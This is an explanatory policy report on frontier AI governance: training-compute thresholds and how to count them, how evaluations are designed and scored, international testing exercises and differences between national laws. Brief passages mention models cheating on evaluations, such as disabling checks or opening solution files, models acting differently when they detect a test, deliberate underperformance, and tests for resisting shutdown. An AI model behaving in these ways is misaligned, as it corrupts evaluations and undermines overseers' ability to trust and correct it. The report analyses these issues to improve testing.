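The 2024 *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, sets out counting rules that resemble the Commission's guidance in several places. Developers often delete intermediate results during training and recalculate them later, which saves memory but adds operations. The Forum would exclude these extra operations because they do not make the model more capable. It would also exclude compute used for abandoned versions of the model, since nothing from them goes explicitly into the final one.

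The Forum would also accept any approximations that together change the total by less than 5 per cent. It would count a chat model and a separate safety filter in the same product as two models if they had not been trained together. A developer with many variants of one model would report only the best one in each period of, say, six months, because assessing every variant would cost a great deal and add little information.

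*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that exclusions like these leave loopholes. When a low count brings legal advantages, developers have a reason to move work into the excluded categories. The paper therefore proposes counting everything a developer spends on a project upstream of the finished system, including recomputation and discarded branches. The main exceptions are resources already free and open to everyone, and work that only reduces risks to society.

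Their main worry is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". They point to DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, one of the models it learned from.

A hypothetical example shows how much compute can go uncounted. Suppose a developer has a private teacher model with the same size and training compute as Llama 3.1 405B. Generating 1 trillion tokens with the teacher, at 2N operations per token, takes 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The developer then trains a 30-billion-parameter student on 10 trillion tokens, including the teacher's 1 trillion, which takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the Commission's guidelines, the student's total is about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the rule that Casper and colleagues propose, which also counts the teacher's training compute, the total is about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, more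 than fifteen times as much.

Casper and colleagues praised the Commission's draft guidelines for counting teacher models, but the final guidelines exclude the teacher's training and count only the compute used to generate private data. One argument for the exclusion is that a full count would add the same training ten times if ten students learned from one teacher. Another is that the Commission should already know about any teacher on the European market. The exclusion is harder to defend when the developer has not released the teacher.

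Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The Forum wants to count the compute that shaped one model, while Casper and colleagues want to count the compute that a project used. The Forum seems to have the better argument on recomputation, since counting it would give two identical models different totals just because one developer was short of memory. Casper and colleagues seem to be right that the narrow count misses something important about distillation, because a good teacher model can pass on abilities that the student's own training would never have produced. Both sides have an interest in the outcome. The Forum speaks for companies that would have to report, and Schreier works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation.

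Casper and colleagues also want an itemised report that auditors can examine, with a reason for every exemption. They want a separate threshold for spending, because a developer can trade money for compute. For example, it can pay people to write text, which is expensive but uses no compute, instead of generating the text cheaply with a model, which uses a lot.

Their exemption for safety work is more doubtful. Erben and colleagues advise against excluding a technique because of its purpose, since safety training can also make a model more capable. Under the exemption, developers would have to justify each claim that an activity only reduced risk, and a regulator would have to judge those claims.

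### Low precision, trial and error, and longer thinking

Halving the number of bits in each number typically lets a chip do about twice as many operations per second. Many developers therefore train with 16-bit numbers, and some with 8-bit ones. The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both count every operation equally, whatever its precision. That seems reasonable, because Erben and colleagues report that for the same number of operations a 32-bit model performs only marginally better than a 16-bit one. But anyone using the hardware method has to use the chip's peak speed for the precision used in training. A developer that trained in 8-bit arithmetic but used the 16-bit speed would report about half the true total.

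Extremely low precision is harder to deal with. BitNet, an experimental design, replaces most multiplications with simple additions. For such models, Erben and colleagues suggest lowering the 6 in the formula to as little as 0.16. The count for a run with Llama's parameters and tokens would then fall from 3.8 × 10^25 to about 1.0 × 10^24. But they derive the 0.16 from the energy that each kind of operation consumes, which is hard to reconcile with their own advice to calculate the operations that the model actually performs.

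In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times and the developer adjusts it so that successful attempts become more likely. Most of the compute can go into the attempts. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and by Erben and colleagues' figures it used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and 10^11 to learn from it. Counting only the learning would therefore miss more than 99 per cent of the compute. Erben and colleagues would include the search, because its results depend on the model's current state and would be much less useful for training another model. The Commission's general rule also appears to count the search, although it lets developers leave out the compute used to train separate models that score the attempts.

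Users can also have a finished model use more compute on a question, for instance by letting it reason for longer or taking the best of many answers. This compute isn't counted in the training total. Erben and colleagues consider it outside the scope of a threshold for developers because it is used downstream. Compute does count when the developer uses the same techniques during training to produce better examples. Two models with equal totals can therefore differ considerably in what they can do, depending on how much compute users apply to each question.

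### How well does compute predict ability?

Heim and Koessler argue that compute is the best measure for picking out models that deserve a closer look. A developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas test results come only afterwards. Compute is also easy to calculate, outsiders can check it in principle, and a high total suggests that a company can afford the paperwork. They recommend using compute as a first filter, then using evaluations to decide which safeguards a model needs.

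There is strong evidence, from a set of 231 language models, that those trained with more compute are better at predicting the next token. But predicting tokens is only loosely related to danger, and compute does not reliably predict performance on any single task. Researchers raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a standard set of mathematics problems from 45 to 68 per cent with extra training that used about 2 per cent as much compute as the original training. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that post-training improvements can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. By those estimates, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 2.5 × 10^25 or even 10^26.

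Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, concluded that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 came later and was generally the stronger model. A plausible explanation is that OpenAI gained more from post-training a smaller model than from a larger pre-training run. A compute threshold between the two totals would have given OpenAI extra duties for the weaker model but not for the stronger one. This is an outside estimate, and one pair of models is little evidence of a general trend, but it suggests that compute is a poor way to rank models whose totals are close.

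Training compute is a much better guide to capability when the models being compared differ widely in compute. The compute used for training has grown by about eight orders of magnitude in a decade, and a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is very likely to be more capable than a model of the same generation trained with 10^23. A regulator can therefore rely on the count to exclude thousands of small models, but has to test two frontier models to find out which is more dangerous.

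Tests could also replace the count. A study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's research centre, proposes combining several benchmark results into a simple measure of capability. Erben and colleagues see two difficulties with benchmark thresholds: nobody can test a model before it exists, and a developer could train a model to do badly on purpose. EU law uses compute but allows for errors in both directions. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can place a model below the threshold in the systemic-risk class.

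### Can anyone check the total?

How much outsiders can check depends on what developers publish. Mistral Large 4's total and active parameter counts are public, so anyone who also knew its number of training tokens could calculate its training compute. In 2025 Erben and colleagues wrote that reports of training compute were unusual, and that only DeepSeek, among the companies that had recently released reasoning models, had shared detailed information about its training methods or use of compute. The notices that developers send to the Commission don't help the public much, because the Commission has to protect trade secrets. The industry submission on the draft guidelines called compute totals potentially "highly sensitive information".

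A regulator can start checking a report by comparing the estimates from the two methods, which would catch a large mistake such as the 21-fold error with the sparse model. Erben and colleagues would require developers to submit both estimates, and they regard a gap of more than ten times as evidence that the developer has broken the rules. They would then take the geometric mean of the two estimates, which is the square root of their product. For estimates of 8 × 10^24 and 1.12 × 10^25, which differ by the average factor of 1.4, the mean is about 9.5 × 10^24.

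Small omissions would go undetected, because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. If a developer left out a fifth of its operations, as in the earlier example, the true total would be 25 per cent above the reported one, which is within even the Commission's narrower 30 per cent margin. Leaving them out on purpose would still break the rule, which asks for the developer's best judgement. The developer also supplies the numbers for both methods and could understate the amount of training text and the length of the run in the same proportion. The regulator can make this harder by asking for a third estimate based on electricity use.

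Comparing methods also requires the developer to disclose its parameter and token counts, which would be useful to competitors. Chip numbers and running times are usually less sensitive. This is partly why Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method if a regulator has to choose.

They also suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This requires no confidential information, since anyone can run a benchmark on a released model. But if Epoch AI is right about GPT-5, an honest developer with better methods would also look suspicious, so a surprising score can justify little more than further questions.

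Neither approach helps much if a developer never reports a run. A regulator would then have to find out who has enough chips to carry one out. Cloud companies already record what hardware each customer rents and for how long, because they bill for it, and these records put an upper limit on the compute a customer could have used. Governments could require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, much as banks have to identify theirs. The records would reveal little about a model's design, but they would show how much computing a company buys, and cloud companies may resist sharing confidential information about their customers. A developer could also split a run among several providers or use its own data centres. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need help from other governments.

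Regulators can also keep a register of large computing clusters, using company disclosures, chip sales, energy use and satellite images. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. Meta's 16,384 chips have a combined peak of about 1.6 × 10^19 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, roughly a sixth of that cut-off. At 40 per cent utilisation, they could reach 10^25 FLOP in under three weeks. A register with the US cut-off would have missed this cluster, although it was large enough to train a model well above the EU threshold.

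Until recently, developers of the most advanced models needed to concentrate their chips at one site, according to *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026). Even a good register may become less useful if developers can now spread a training run over many smaller sites, because a regulator who watches only the largest ones will miss some of it. A register also shows only what a company could have trained, since the same chips can serve customers or run unrelated experiments.

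Employees can report omissions from a compute count that outsiders might miss. An engineer may know that a manager decided to leave a training stage out of the total, even when the estimates look normal. The AI Act extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. A confidential report to a regulator need not reveal anything to competitors, but this works only if someone knows about the omission and is willing to report it. In a large company, few people may see the whole count.

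Inspectors could check the developer's records of how long the chips ran and how heavily they were used. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, something fails about every half hour, so Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages instead of a log for every chip. Under a more ambitious proposal, which they attribute to Shavit, the chips would record their own activity for inspectors to read at regular intervals, and governments would track where the chips went. This could detect false totals and hidden training runs. The technology was not available when they wrote in 2025, and it would need the cooperation of chipmakers, cloud companies, developers and many governments. Detailed logs might also reveal a lot about how a company trains its models, so developers would want a say in who the inspectors were, especially if they came from a country with competing developers.

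## How are models tested, and how much of the method is agreed?

Testing a model involves many more choices than counting its training compute, and they can change the result much more. When METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, its estimates of one ability ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it scored the model's cheating. Government testing institutes have agreed on a fair amount of method since 2024, but mostly on what testers should record and disclose, and much less on the settings that affect the score.

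### One evaluation, from objective to report

To test whether a new model would help a novice with dangerous chemistry, a government institute might use DualChem. The company Scale AI built this benchmark (a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers) with NIST's AI testing centre, formerly CAISI and now CAISSI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, DualChem has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or bad ends. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which generally got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67 per cent.

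AISI reports that the French institute, INESIA, advises testers to start from the decision the result will inform and ask which results would change it. Here the decision might be whether the model needs stronger safeguards before release. The tester then has to define what the test measures. DualChem is an imperfect measure for this decision because a novice with a correct answer still has to obtain materials and carry out the work. A score of 67 per cent therefore doesn't show how much further the novice would get with the model than with a search engine.

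Measuring that takes an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who don't. Guidance on these studies is at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a first public draft in November, with comments open until 22 February. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, a term the US government has taken up for advanced AI.)

If the institute settles for DualChem, its next step is elicitation. To keep testers from tuning the set-up to the final questions, NAAIMES recommends splitting the benchmark into three separate sets. The tester experiments freely on two to five questions, adjusts instructions and settings on 70 to 80 per cent of them, and looks at the remaining 20 to 30 per cent only for the final score. With 600 questions, that might leave 150 for the final score. For a model that gets 67 per cent right, the 95 per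 cent margin of error is then about

1.96 × √(0.67 × 0.33 / 150) ≈ 7.5 percentage points,

compared with 3.8 points if the tester had used all 600. Careful elicitation therefore costs precision, unless the question bank is so large that a small share of it is enough for tuning. NAAIMES calls its percentages a rule of thumb for this reason.

Elicitation also takes time, which outside testers often lack. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, was due to have five business days with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release but got four, and it narrowed its assessment, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to AEF-1, a standard for minimum testing conditions that several testing organisations have voluntarily adopted. Rushed testers are more likely to miss an ability than to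 report one that isn't there, so short access tends to make a model look safer.

Safeguards can have the same effect, because a refused question scores no points. Developers therefore often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). The company that hosts the model can also affect its score, since some hosts store its parameters at lower precision or let it read less text at once. NAAIMES advises testers to record the host and check early results against published ones.

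The tester next chooses the harness and the inference budget. The harness might let the model search the literature and run calculations, or give it only the question. The inference budget is how much computation the model may use on each answer, usually by reasoning for longer. NAAIMES finds that more reasoning generally raises scores, but the size of the gain depends on the subject, and advanced mathematics is among the most sensitive.

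The number of attempts can matter even more. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of answering any given question correctly on each attempt, and the tester allows five.

| What counts as the score | Result |
|---|---|
| Average over all attempts | 30% |
| Questions with at least one correct attempt | 83% |
| Questions with at least three correct attempts | 16% |
| Questions with five correct attempts | 0.2% |

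All four numbers are calculated from the same answers. The second is the natural choice if an attacker can try repeatedly and recognise success, and the last is closer to what a hospital would want to know. A different model that always got the same 30 per cent of questions right and always failed the rest would score 30 per cent on all four, so the two models would have the same average.

Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but for open answers testers increasingly use another language model as a judge, with a detailed marking scheme. NAAIMES wants testers to check a sample of the judge's marks against human ones. The report should then give the uncertainty, the model version and the settings, and the tester should keep complete logs, including the judge's. NIST applied statistical models called generalised linear mixed models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks,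 and says that in many cases this method measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

### How far the score can move

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and 99.9 per cent with a second harness, which used features OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps in its working memory.

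The foundation treats the lower score as the one to compare with other models' scores. That seems right for a ranking, because every model is tested with the same set-up. But a regulator worried about what users could do with Astra should care at least as much about the higher score, since users can have good harnesses too. If a law imposed duties on models that scored above 80 per cent, whether it covered Astra would depend on which harness was used in the test.

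METR times skilled people on tasks, gives the same tasks to models, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. Its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on the scoring rule because some of Sol's successes involved cheating. NAAIMES lists common ways for models to cheat, such as finding the answers online, switching off the checks that would have failed them, or opening a solution file left in the test environment. Cheating is widespread enough that NIST built a tool to search its old test records for it.

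Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours when runs with cheating were scored as failures, about 71 hours when they were dropped, and more than 270 hours when they were scored as successes. None of these methods is obviously correct, because a run with cheating doesn't show whether the model can do the task. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the two higher figures show little more than that the time horizon is long.

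The estimates of 11.3 and 270 hours differ by more than four and a half doublings, even though the model and tasks are the same. Few tasks are that long, so how a tester scores a handful of runs can shift the whole estimate.

Two reports that name the same benchmark may therefore have measured different things. Sometimes even the questions differ. The MATH benchmark contains 12,500 competition problems, but a score "on MATH" often comes from a selection of 500. To compare two scores, a reader needs the version of the questions, the harness, the inference budget, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the state of the safeguards. If any of these is missing, a ten-point gap between two developers' models could easily come from differences in the tests.

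### What government institutes have tried together

NAAIMES members have run three joint tests to find out whether institutes in different countries can test a model in the same way. The US, UK and Singaporean institutes led the first, a pilot that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described as a proof of concept. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, multilingual ability, and whether it made up claims that were not in a text they gave it. Their main aim was to learn how to run a joint test.

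The second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The participants put more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to two open-weight models, which anyone can download. They used ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu, and covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass the models' safeguards.

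The safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and the difference depended on the type of harm. The institutes also compared the language models that acted as judges with human reviewers, and the models' reliability varied too. The participants concluded that translators need to adapt prompts to the local culture and that human markers need clearer instructions. The finding about judges is probably the most important for mutual recognition. If an automated judge works well in English but badly in Telugu, two institutes can follow the same written procedure and still produce scores that aren't comparable.

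In their third exercise, published in July 2025, the institutes turned to AI agents. The tests covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The EU's AI Office and two other members ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The participants used tasks from public benchmarks and focused on problems of method, because they considered agent testing too new for the scores to mean much.

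The US helped lead the pilot but is not among the named participants in either later exercise. It remained active in NAAIMES's work on guidance, though, and hosted the December 2025 meeting that prepared the first consensus statement.

### What they agree on

That statement appeared in February 2026 as UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Members agreed that testers should:

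- set out what they are testing for before they begin;
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test;
- decide whether they want a model's best performance or its typical performance, and choose the settings to match;
- check the quality of results, for example by reading transcripts;
- describe each evaluation separately;
- write headline findings that non-specialists can follow;
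- estimate uncertainty and make tests realistic;
- consider different languages and cultures.

These points would rule out much current practice, such as publishing a single score in a developer's release notes without explaining how it was produced. But they don't settle either of the disputes above. ARC Prize could satisfy every point by publishing either of its scores for Astra and explaining the choice, and METR could do the same with any of its three figures for Sol.

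The members also listed five questions they had not settled. Should every test rest on a risk model, an explanation of how the measured ability could lead to real harm? What should testers with little money or time do first? What should testers publish? How flexible should report templates be? How should testers assess whole AI systems, such as a chatbot with its filters and tools, as opposed to the model inside? Members have since published their own answers to some of these. For example, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for more work on whole systems because these are what people use.

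The best-practice document of July 2026 is more specific. It says that testers who compare models should always use the same marking criteria and judges, but need not use the same instructions and settings, because wording that suits one model may suit another badly. A tester who wants to measure each model's best performance may have to prompt each one differently.

NAAIMES doesn't set a number of attempts or an inference budget, and it doesn't say how to score a run in which the model cheated. It asks testers to record the number of attempts and the budget, and to look for cheating. It also leaves open whether a cheaper version of a test that uses less compute counts as good practice, which matters to smaller institutes. Two members could follow the document and publish different scores for the same model, but an official who read both reports should be able to work out why.

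### The NIST and ISO drafts

In January 2026, NIST published NIST AI 800-2, the draft that NAAIMES's document draws on. It covers automated benchmarks for language models and agents, and is mainly for technical staff at companies, government bodies and outside testers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three groups of practices: defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. Adoption is voluntary. Comments on the draft closed on 31 March, and NAAIMES was still citing the draft in July.

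Researchers at Princeton University objected in their comments that accuracy alone is not enough and asked NIST to make reliability a separate objective. This could matter because two models can have the same average but very different records over five attempts, as in the earlier example.

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), another draft, offers a four-stage method for organisations to design assessments around their own goals, rather than one procedure for everyone to follow. That suits a hospital and a bank testing different products, but two assessments designed this way may have no tasks in common.

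ISO and IEC are working with a wider group of countries on a testing document, ISO/IEC 42119-8. Singapore proposed it, and it covers systems that take text and generate text. More than 35 national bodies, including those of the US, the UK and China, attended the April 2026 meeting that considered it, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). China is not a member of NAAIMES, so this is one of the few places where Chinese and American experts could work on the same testing document.

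The draft covers benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, the British standards body's notice of the proposal, limits red teaming to attacks through prompts, which excludes, for example, data poisoning (tampering with the training material). The draft is meant to set out what a test should achieve and which concerns it should cover, but not figures such as a minimum number of prompts, so a laboratory that used 50 prompts and one that used 50,000 could both comply.

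By June 2026, ISO had listed the document as an approved project with a working-group draft, which is an early stage. It is a Technical Specification, which ISO uses when a subject is still developing or when full agreement on an International Standard is not yet possible.

### Why "High" at one company isn't a level at another

Developers have their own rules for interpreting test results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework with capability thresholds, and each framework has a level for models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction. The table compares that level in the versions that applied in late 2025.

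| Company and level | Who gets the help | What the help leads to |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" (biological and chemical) | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds | Making or obtaining such weapons, and deploying them |
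| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |

A model might be able to guide a biology graduate through making a known toxin but be little help in spreading it. That model could reach OpenAI's level, which concerns creating the threat, but not Anthropic's, which also requires help with deploying it. A model that helped someone build and use a radiological device could reach Anthropic's level but not OpenAI's, because OpenAI's category excludes radiological weapons. Google DeepMind's level depends on expected harm, so whether a model reached it would also depend on how many people might try to cause harm and how many they might injure.

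The companies also use different baselines to measure how much a model helps. OpenAI compared a model with the tools available in 2021. A tester who compared the same model with today's search engines and older chatbots would find less added help.

Developers sometimes treat a model as having reached a capability level before a test has shown that it has the ability. In 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" and Anthropic applied its CBRN-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, both as a precaution, before either had concluded that its model was that capable. The wording of the thresholds also keeps changing. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and one of its thresholds now concerns novel chemical or biological weapons, which OpenAI's 2025 framework placed in the level above "High".

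A shared test would not remove these differences. OpenAI and Anthropic could run the same chemistry questions in the same harness, get the same score and still reach different conclusions, because each makes its own assumptions about who the attacker is and what the attacker lacks. To translate between their levels, they would first need to agree on the risk model, which is the first item on NAAIMES's list of open questions.

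### When developers test each other

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried something close to this. In the summer of 2025, each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings in August. Anthropic tested for behaviour such as flattering users, helping with misuse and resisting shutdown. OpenAI tested whether Claude models followed the right instructions when instructions conflicted, how well they resisted attempts to bypass their safeguards, and how often they made things up.

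In the tests for made-up facts, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined far fewer and made more errors. Which company did better depends on the scoring rule. For example, one hypothetical model might decline 70 of 100 questions and get 20 right and 10 wrong, while another declines 10 and gets 50 right and 40 wrong. With one point per correct answer and no penalty for wrong ones, the first scores 20 and the second 50. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, both score 10. With a two-point penalty, the first scores 0 and the second −30.

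OpenAI cautioned against treating the results as exact comparisons, since each company knew its own models much better than the other's. Still, the exercise showed that two competitors can give each other enough access to run useful tests. Each used its own methods, so they didn't have to agree on whose test to use. However, the models were already public, and getting companies to exchange unreleased ones would be much harder.

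### What to leave open, and what to keep secret

The case for waiting is strongest with agents. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that each step from a model to a system to several interacting systems adds new sources of variation to the result. If regulators required one harness for testing agents now, it would probably suit some companies' models better than others, and its results could soon understate what a good commercial set-up can do. The ARC Prize result suggests that the understatement could be large.

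Pass marks for good behaviour also look premature, because models sometimes detect that they are being tested and act differently. Testers can count how often a model writes that it may be in a test, but NAAIMES regards measuring unwritten detection as an open research problem. Without that measurement, nobody can tell how well a pass in the laboratory predicts behaviour outside it.

However, if testers can choose every setting, a developer can pick the ones that make its model look best. One compromise is to require two results, one with a common harness and one with the best set-up the tester can find, as ARC Prize in effect published for Astra. Regulators could also require testers to report the inference budget, the number of attempts and how they treated cheating. This would add little work, because testers already know these facts, and no company would have to change its method.

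A different problem with fixed question sets is that once the questions are public, they can end up in training data, and a model may then score well from memory. Governments are responding by withholding test questions. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that NIST started a programme in July 2026 in which developers submit models for testing on data the developers never see. The programme's first subjects are quantum science, genomics and public safety.

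Secrecy conflicts with the agreed principle that others should be able to repeat a test, most sharply in tests for weapons and hacking, where the questions themselves could help an attacker. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), the Canadian institute argues for openness about purposes and methods combined with "selective disclosure", where testers withhold sensitive question sets and details of successful attacks on safeguards. This seems a sensible default for publication, but it doesn't solve the problem between governments. A ministry in Brussels that receives a score from a secret American test can read how the test worked but can't tell whether the questions were any good. CAISI's agreements with developers even allow for testing in classified settings.

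The institutes could share their questions in confidence, but each extra holder adds to the risk of a leak. If each of NAAIMES's ten members independently had a 2 per cent chance of leaking a question set in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 per cent. A test's owner could instead test other countries' models itself and share only the scores. The other governments would then have to trust the owner's marking, and for the most dangerous subjects the models' developers might have to hand over versions without safeguards. CAISI has been working with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, which might in time reduce how much each side has to reveal. For now, a government that refuses both arrangements has to write its own questions, and its scores won't be comparable with anyone else's.

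## Where do national rules already differ?

Existing laws differ most in how they determine which models they cover. New York, Illinois and South Korea have set their compute thresholds at 10^26, the same as California's, while the EU's is 10^25. China's binding rules apply to companies that offer a service to the public, regardless of how much compute went into the model.

Suppose a company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and offers it to the public as a chatbot in all these places.

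| Rule | Status in late 2026 | What brings a model under it | The 5 × 10^25 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | More than 10^25 FLOP, for systemic-risk duties | Covered |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | The developer signs | Covered if the developer signed |
| California, SB 53 | Law | More than 10^26 operations | Not covered |
| New York, RAISE Act | Law, effective January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | Not covered |
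| Illinois, SB 315 | Law, effective January 2027, audits from 2028 | More than 10^26 operations | Not covered |
| US federal pre-release review | Voluntary | The developer agrees | Reviewed if the developer agrees |
| White House accord | Voluntary | The company signs | Covered if the company signed |
| China, generative AI service rules | Law | A service to the public in mainland China | Covered |
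| China, AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Guidance | None | Advice only |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Law | 10^26 FLOP or more, for safety duties | No safety duties |

Only the EU and China therefore impose legal safety duties on this model, for unrelated reasons. But the three American states count compute from later training together with compute from the original run. If the company spent another 6 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^26, and the model would come under all three state laws and the South Korean safety duties. The company would then face the duties below.

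| Rule | What the developer reports, and to whom | Who tests | What becomes public | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Compute notice, evaluations and serious incidents, to the AI Office | Developer, usually with outside evaluators under the Code; the Commission can also test | Little | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | Incidents and risks from internal use, to the Office of Emergency Services | Developer | Safety framework, summaries of risk assessments | $1 million per violation |
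| New York | The same, plus ownership and contacts, to the Department of Financial Services | Developer | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois | Much as in New York, to the emergency management agency; incidents also to the Attorney General | Developer; an outside auditor checks compliance | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | As in New York |
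| US federal review | The model itself, 30 days before release | Federal agencies | Not the classified tests | None |
| China, service rules | Security assessment and filing, to the cyberspace regulator | Developer or a hired tester; regulators can inspect | Not the test results | Suspension of the service, plus penalties under other laws |
| South Korea | Results of risk management, to the science ministry | Developer | No duty to publish the results | 30 million won (roughly $20,000) |

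Penalties differ widely. A developer with $20 billion in worldwide turnover faces a maximum penalty of $600 million in Europe and $1 million for a first violation in New York.

### Europe's presumption, and the standards it lacks

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A developer who disagrees must include evidence when it notifies the Commission that the model has crossed that threshold.

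These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2025). The Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself, impose fines and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the company in the example would still have months to prepare if it had released its model in July 2025.

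The Code of Practice gives developers one way to show that they comply. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models that pose systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Signing the Code changes what a developer reports more than what the law requires of it. Mayer Brown reports that the Commission will mainly check whether signatories keep to the Code, and may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. Other developers can expect more requests for information. The Commission suggests that they compare their own measures with the Code's, point by point, and explain the gaps. Two developers with the same model could therefore send the AI Office quite different documents, so the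 Code standardises reporting less than it appears to.

The remedy would usually be formal European standards. Once the Commission has approved a standard and cited it in the EU's official journal, authorities and courts presume that a company following it complies with the matching part of the law. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver an initial batch under the AI Act by 30 April 2025, but they missed the deadline. *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022, updated 2025) cites press reports that, as of May 2025, most of the standards were expected shortly after August 2026 and would cover only part of what the Commission had requested. The EU has since postponed the duties that these standards support to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

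The postponement matters less for frontier models because this batch of standards covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and leaves out general-purpose models. Even if every standard in it were finished, the company in the example could not use them to prove that its systemic-risk tests were adequate. Pouget and colleagues also think the drafters are unlikely to set numerical limits like those for lead in food, because AI products are too varied and too new. They expect the standards to describe a process and leave much to expert judgement.

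### Three states, one threshold

California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model in almost the same words. They also share a definition of catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model providing expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control.

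The states reached this common wording by copying. In March 2026, New York replaced its own 2025 text with one much closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' required safety frameworks and transparency reports as identical. Illinois then modelled its law on both, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). This resembles Morrow's solution to a coordination problem, in which one party leads and the others follow. Coordination was probably easy here because the laws cover the same few companies and neither New York nor Illinois had to abandon years of practice under a different rule.

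New York and Illinois followed California but added requirements of their own. California gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they have good reason to believe one has happened. All three states require disclosure within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state until they have filed a statement of their owners, addresses and contacts. They must renew it every two years, and the state can fine late filers $1,000 a day. Illinois requires a similar statement every year.

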